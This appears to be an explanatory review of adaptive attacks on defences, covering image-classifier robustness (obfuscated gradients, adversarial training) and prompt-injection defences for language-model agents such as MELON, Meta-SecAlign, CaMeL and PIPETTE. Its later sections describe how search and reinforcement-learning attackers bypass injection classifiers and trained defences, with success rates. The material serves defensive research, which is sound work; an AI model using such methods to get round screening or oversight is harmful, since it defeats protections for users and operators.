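People who propose a defence usually test it with existing attacks, so the success rate they report is for attackers who don't know about the defence. Once the defence is public, attackers can study it and design attacks around it, and the rate may rise sharply. Researchers can estimate that later rate in advance by using an adaptive attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define this as an attack constructed after the defence is complete, using knowledge of the defence and respecting only the limits of its threat model, such as a perturbation budget. One successful attack is enough to show that a defence can fail, but its designers would have to rule out every attack to show that it always works.

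### Image defences that only hid gradients

Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference that claimed robustness against attackers who have the model's weights, but offered no mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on "obfuscated gradients", which stop gradient attacks from working but leave the adversarial examples in place. New attacks defeated six of these seven defences completely and the other partly.

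Some of these defences added a step with no useful gradient, such as saving the image as a JPEG. Others changed the image or the network at random, so a gradient computed for one random draw was unreliable for the next. The rest passed the image through a long chain of computations, which made the gradient shrink towards zero or grow extremely large.

An attacker can often replace a missing gradient with an approximation. Suppose a defence passes the image x through a cleaning step g before the classifier f, and g changes the image only slightly. The attacker runs the image through both steps but ignores g when working backwards:

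gradient of f(g(x)) ≈ gradient of f, computed at the point g(x)

Each gradient estimate is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps. Athalye and colleagues attacked defences that make random changes by averaging the gradient over many draws. This method, called expectation over transformation, is also used to make printed patterns work from many angles.

| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy under the designers' attack | Accuracy under the adaptive attack |
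|---|---|---|---|
| Image transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves each image towards more probable ones | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |

The paper that proposed random resizing dismissed a stronger attack, over many more of the random choices, as computationally impossible. Thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained models. Without it, adversarial training kept 47 per cent accuracy at the same budget.

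In the designers' own tests of thermometer encoding, adversarial images computed on another model cut the network's accuracy to 67 per cent, while an attack that used the network's own weights left it at 80 per cent. An attacker with the weights should never do worse than one without them, so the white-box attack was evidently failing to find adversarial images that existed. An evaluation is also suspect if a one-step attack beats an iterative one, or if an attack with an unlimited budget succeeds less than 100 per cent of the time.

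Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues built these lessons into the rules of the *RobustBench* leaderboard. They generally accept only defences that have usable gradients, use no randomness and contain no optimisation loop, unless the designers can prove a guarantee. The rules exclude some defences that might work, but they make a standard attack such as AutoAttack much more reliable on the rest.

### Adversarial training and its cost

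The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences in the study that did not hide gradients, and its claims survived. Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest loss after an attacker has done their worst to each image:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

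Adversarial training is a min-max problem. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which Mądry and colleagues solve approximately with projected gradient descent. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the resulting images. Training alternates between the two, so every weight update uses attacks computed against the current network. With seven attack steps, an update takes about eight gradient computations instead of one.

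The other surviving defence shows why fresh attacks matter. Its designers trained a model on quick one-step attacks and on stored iterative attacks computed against an earlier model. At a budget of 0.015, the model's accuracy was about 15 per cent, compared with over 70 per cent for Mądry and colleagues' method. The methods differed in other ways too, but a network trained on stored attacks can learn to resist those attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones.

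In May 2026 the best CIFAR-10 network in RobustBench's model table classified 73.71 per cent of images correctly under attack and 93.68 per cent without an attack. The attacks had an L-infinity budget of 8/255, which limits them to changes that people barely notice. An ordinary network in the same table scored 0 per cent under attack and 94.78 per cent without one. The best entry from 2019 scored 59.53 per cent under attack, so the best score rose by 14 points in five years.

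The comparison with that ordinary network makes robustness look cheap, at about one point of accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with better baselines:

| Test | Mean accuracy without attack | Gap to an ordinary model of the same or similar design | Gap to the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 87.5% | 7.6 points | 12.0 points |
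| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 91.8% | 3.5 points | 7.7 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 66.6% | 17.5 points | 29.5 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 73.1% | 8.5 points | 17.9 points |

The gap between a robust model and an ordinary one of similar design comes closer to isolating the accuracy lost to robust training itself, while the gap to the most accurate model available is what a customer gives up by choosing the robust one. For about half of the robust models, no ordinary result existed for the exact design, so Bunzel used a related one. This mattered most on CIFAR-100, where exact matches alone give a gap of 14.0 points.

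Bunzel ranks a different CIFAR-10 network, MeanSparse, as the most robust, at 75.28 per cent, but RobustBench's table lists it at 73.10 per cent. A later, stronger attack may explain the lower figure, since Croce and colleagues invite outsiders to submit better evaluations.

These averages allow a more realistic version of Raff and colleagues' break-even calculation, which assumed that attacks never lower a robust model's accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with the L-infinity budget, the average robust model is 7.6 points less accurate than an ordinary model on unattacked images, but it classifies 53.4 per cent of attacked images correctly, while an ordinary model gets almost none right. If all errors are equally serious, the robust model is the better choice only when attacks make up more than about 12 per cent of inputs (7.6 divided by 7.6 + 53.4).

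### Twelve language-model defences

Defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection have gone through the same cycle. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve of them, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve. The team adapted existing methods to each defence: gradient search, reinforcement learning, genetic search and a contest with more than 500 participants. It included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

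Three of the defences only change the prompt. Spotlighting marks outside text with special delimiters, and sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1 per cent of the time, while the genetic search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. RPO adds a computed prompt meant to block jailbreaks, and an attacker trained by reinforcement learning got past it 98 per cent of the time. The attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injections, rose from 2 to 96 per cent. The genetic search also got past three of four screening classifiers more than 90 per cent of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71 per cent of the time.

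These jumps combine the effects of repeated attempts and knowledge of the defence. A fixed attack usually gets one try at each task, while a search keeps revising its attack, which would raise the success rate even if the attacker knew nothing about the defence. The results for MELON help to separate the two effects. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call again, the call probably came from an injection. The search reached a success rate of 76 per cent against MELON without information about how the defence worked, and 95 per cent with full knowledge. Repeated attempts therefore accounted for most of the search's success against MELON, and knowledge of the defence added 19 percentage points.

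Nasr and colleagues warn that the figures cannot be compared between defences, because each used its own benchmark. The attackers also had ample computing power, and against the classifiers the search received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, a score that a company could keep secret. But the human contestants did better with less feedback. As a group, they broke every scenario in a selected set, while the search broke 69 per cent.

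### Three kinds of defence and what they cost

A defence can also make an agent less useful. He et al., who developed PIPETTE, tested several defences on AgentDojo against the same five fixed attacks. These are the averages for the open model Llama 3.1 8B. In the third column, a user's task counts as finished even if the agent also did what the attacker wanted.

| Defence | Attack success | User's tasks finished under attack | User's tasks finished without attack |
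|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 33.1% | 40.2% |
| Meta-SecAlign (training) | 0.8% | 32.6% | 29.9% |
| PromptGuard (screening) | 4.6% | 18.1% | 32.0% |
| PIGuard (screening) | 2.5% | 29.5% | 35.1% |
| CaMeL (permission limits) | 1.3% | 28.0% | 41.2% |

#### Training models to rank instructions

Meta-SecAlign teaches a simplified instruction hierarchy, in which the model follows the user and ignores instructions in outside data. Training uses prompts that contain an injection, each with two answers, one that serves the user and one that obeys the injection, and teaches the model to prefer the first.

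This works very well on fixed attacks, but the trained Llama model finished about a quarter fewer ordinary tasks than the original. A model may learn to stop whenever a document contains anything that sounds like a command. SecOPD, a newer training method, also reduced ordinary task completion on the larger Qwen3.6-27B, from 93.8 to 84.5 per cent.

OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss-20b on the instruction hierarchy, yet the five fixed attacks succeeded against it 47.3 per cent of the time on average. The training evidently didn't make the model safe. It may have helped, but no version without it exists for comparison.

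#### Screening the input

A screening classifier checks each tool result before the agent reads it and blocks any that look like an injection. Developers can add one without retraining the agent. How well it works depends heavily on the wording of the attack. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the classifier PromptGuard stopped every injection from two of the five attacks, but 31 per cent of the injections from a third attack succeeded.

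Screening can also make an agent less useful, even when it blocks injections. PromptGuard cut the success rate of injections that imitate role markers from 46.2 to 0.2 per cent on Qwen3-4B, but the share of user tasks that the agent finished fell from 31.9 to 16.2 per cent. He et al. attribute such losses to classifiers discarding the whole tool result, including the information the user needs. An attacker who cannot hijack the agent can therefore still prevent it from finishing the user's task.

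Nasr and colleagues found that a classifier offers little protection against a determined attacker, and that combining several did not solve the problem. They still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attacks. Most of the injections that Google and Forcepoint found on live websites were unsophisticated.

#### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, assumes that some injections will fool the model. It divides the work between two models. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan in a Python-like language. A quarantined model extracts information from emails and web pages but has no access to tools.

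If an employee asks for a summary of supplier mail, CaMeL's plan contains steps for fetching and summarising messages but none for sending them. An injected passage can make the summary false, but it can't add a step that sends a contract to a stranger. This protection doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so rewording the passage doesn't help. A low success rate for fixed attacks is therefore less misleading for CaMeL than for a classifier, although Nasr and colleagues did not include CaMeL among the twelve defences they tested.

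CaMeL works less well on tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads. An instruction such as "Do whatever the supplier asks" cannot become a fixed plan, and He et al. found that CaMeL can block legitimate tool calls in such tasks. Without attacks, task completion with CaMeL fell from 61.9 to 57.7 per cent on Qwen3-4B but rose by one task out of 97 on Llama. Under attack, the agent with CaMeL completed fewer user tasks than the undefended agent on both models.

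Meta's Rule of Two, published in October 2025, is a rule for granting permissions. In one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

- it processes input from untrusted sources
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If a task needs all three, a person should supervise the agent. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta but covers more than data theft, because deleting a file counts as changing something. The rule has no success rate of its own because it limits the harm from an injection without making the model harder to fool. It also permits some risky combinations, such as an agent that has no private data but reads the open web and can make changes. An injection could still damage whatever that agent can change.

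### PIPETTE and the value of varied attacks

Developers who train models to resist injections need examples to train on, and an automated attacker can supply thousands. He et al. tested whether a more successful attacker produces better training examples. They ran RL-Hammer and PISmith, the two attackers trained by reinforcement learning, against Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on 560 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal. They saved every injection that worked and trained the models on each attacker's collection. They used two training methods: reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's, and imitation, in which the model learns to act as it would have without the injection.

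They then tested each trained model on 40 new pairings from AgentDojo, using a fixed attack that imitates role markers and two search methods, TAP and genetic search, with about 250 attempts per pairing. They judged each model by whichever of the three attacks hijacked it most often.

Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 69 per cent of the training pairings and produced 7,132 working injections, compared with 33 per cent and 4,282 for RL-Hammer. The larger collection did not produce the more robust model:

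| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 hijacked | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

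Models trained on PISmith's attacks did worse in three of the four setups, but in two of those the difference was only one or two pairings. The Llama collections were also nearly the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 injections, so those results are weak evidence about the effect of size. Even the gap between 11 and 19 could be luck, since a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten if the two models were equally robust and the results independent. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that more working attacks always make better training data, but it doesn't establish that PISmith's attacks are worse for training than RL-Hammer's.

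#### Many wordings of a few techniques

He and colleagues suspect that PISmith's extra successes came from applying the same few techniques to more tasks. A model trained on a thousand rewordings of one trick may learn to resist only that trick. Counting different words does not reveal this repetition, because two injections may share almost no words but both claim that the user's task is finished.

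To measure variety, they had a language model describe how each injection redirects the agent, without details of the task. An algorithm then reduced the descriptions to a list of at most 32 recurring techniques, and another model graded from 0 to 1 how well the list explained attacks outside the collection. If an attacker kept finding useful new techniques, the grade should have risen as its collection grew. RL-Hammer's grade levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith's stopped rising or fell slightly after the early rounds.

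PIPETTE uses this grade to train its own attacker. Besides the reward for success, the attacker receives a second reward:

variety reward = success × (1 − how well the known techniques explain the injection)

Success is scored 1 or 0, so an unusual injection that fails earns nothing. PIPETTE rebuilds the list every 25 training steps, so a trick that was new in one round earns little in the next. The grade eventually reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama. Models trained on these injections had the lowest hijacking rates in all four setups even though PIPETTE's collection was the largest on both models, so a large collection is evidently not harmful in itself.

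The evidence is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it. Nobody has checked the grader against human judgement, and He and colleagues say they have not shown that lack of variety is the only cause. The training method also made a large difference. Imitation led to fewer hijackings than reinforcement learning with every collection, but on Llama it cut ordinary task completion from 40 per cent to about 16 per cent with RL-Hammer's or PISmith's attacks, so some of the apparent robustness there may come from the model doing little at all.

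#### Training the defender

PIPETTE's own training method is meant to avoid this loss. Before each action, the model must check whether the latest tool result contains an instruction and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. Training also scores individual tokens. The developer knows where the injection is, so software can compare how likely the model is to produce each token when told to ignore the injection and when told to follow it. Tokens that are more likely under the first condition get a higher reward. Scoring each token helps the model learn which part of a long series of actions went wrong, whereas a single score at the end treats an agent that gave up the same as one that obeyed the attacker.

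On fixed attacks from AgentDojo, the complete method reduced the average success rate from 33.3 to 0.5 per cent on Qwen3-4B, from 13.5 to 0.4 per cent on Llama and from 47.3 to 2.2 per cent on gpt-oss-20b. Ordinary task completion rose slightly on the first two models and fell by about one point on gpt-oss-20b. The search attacks were harder to resist:

| Model | Defence | TAP | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
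| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI's own training only | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% |

The drop on gpt-oss-20b, from 37 hijacked pairings to 4, is far too large to be chance. The Llama results are weaker evidence because the search rarely succeeded even without a defence, probably because the attacker was weak. Nasr and colleagues used the same kind of genetic search against Meta-SecAlign, possibly on a different version of the model, and succeeded 96 per cent of the time, while He and colleagues reached 12.5 per cent with an attacking model of only four billion parameters.

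With 40 pairings, each success changes the rate by 2.5 points, and even zero successes are compatible with a true rate of about 7 per cent. He and colleagues also chose pairings on which fixed attacks had already hijacked the undefended Qwen3-4B, so the rates apply to vulnerable tasks, not to the average task.

The searches were adaptive only in that they revised each injection after seeing what the agent did. They received no instructions specific to PIPETTE. An attacker who knew about its two checks could look for text that appears to pass them. PIPETTE has not yet undergone this kind of test, which raised the rate against MELON from 76 to 95 per cent.

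PIPETTE also collects all its attacks against the original model before training, so it misses weaknesses that appear only in the hardened model. In this respect it is closer to the image defence that trained on stored attacks than to the min-max method. OpenAI's GPT-Red, whose attacker and targets train at the same time, is a closer counterpart to adversarial training on images.

### The falling rates of 2026 and the missing general fix

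The attack success rates that developers publish fell steeply in 2026. For example, the rate for indirect injections fell from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent between two of OpenAI's models. Fixed test sets alone cannot explain this, because GPT-Red studies its target and revises its attacks. Success rates also fell, although by less, for attacks that people wrote in Gray Swan's contests. The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke date from 2024 and 2025, so their 90 per cent figures do not show how the newest commercial models would perform against the same effort.

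But a low rate is consistent with the claim that no general fix exists, because the rate describes only the attackers in one test and the claim is about what the best attacker can eventually find. The difference is large when the developer has trained the model against the same attacker used to test it, since outsiders may do much better. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, people with limited information broke every challenge.

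The history of image classifiers gives some support to both views. Adversarial training held up against attacks that broke most other defences, so training can produce real robustness. Yet after more than a decade of research, the best CIFAR-10 network still fails on a quarter of the images under attack, even though the problem is precisely defined. The problem is harder for language models. The min-max method needs a set of permitted changes to search, and for images ε defines that set. An attacker who plants text can write anything that fits on the page, so no training run can search all the possibilities, and there is no agreed way to measure how many it has covered.
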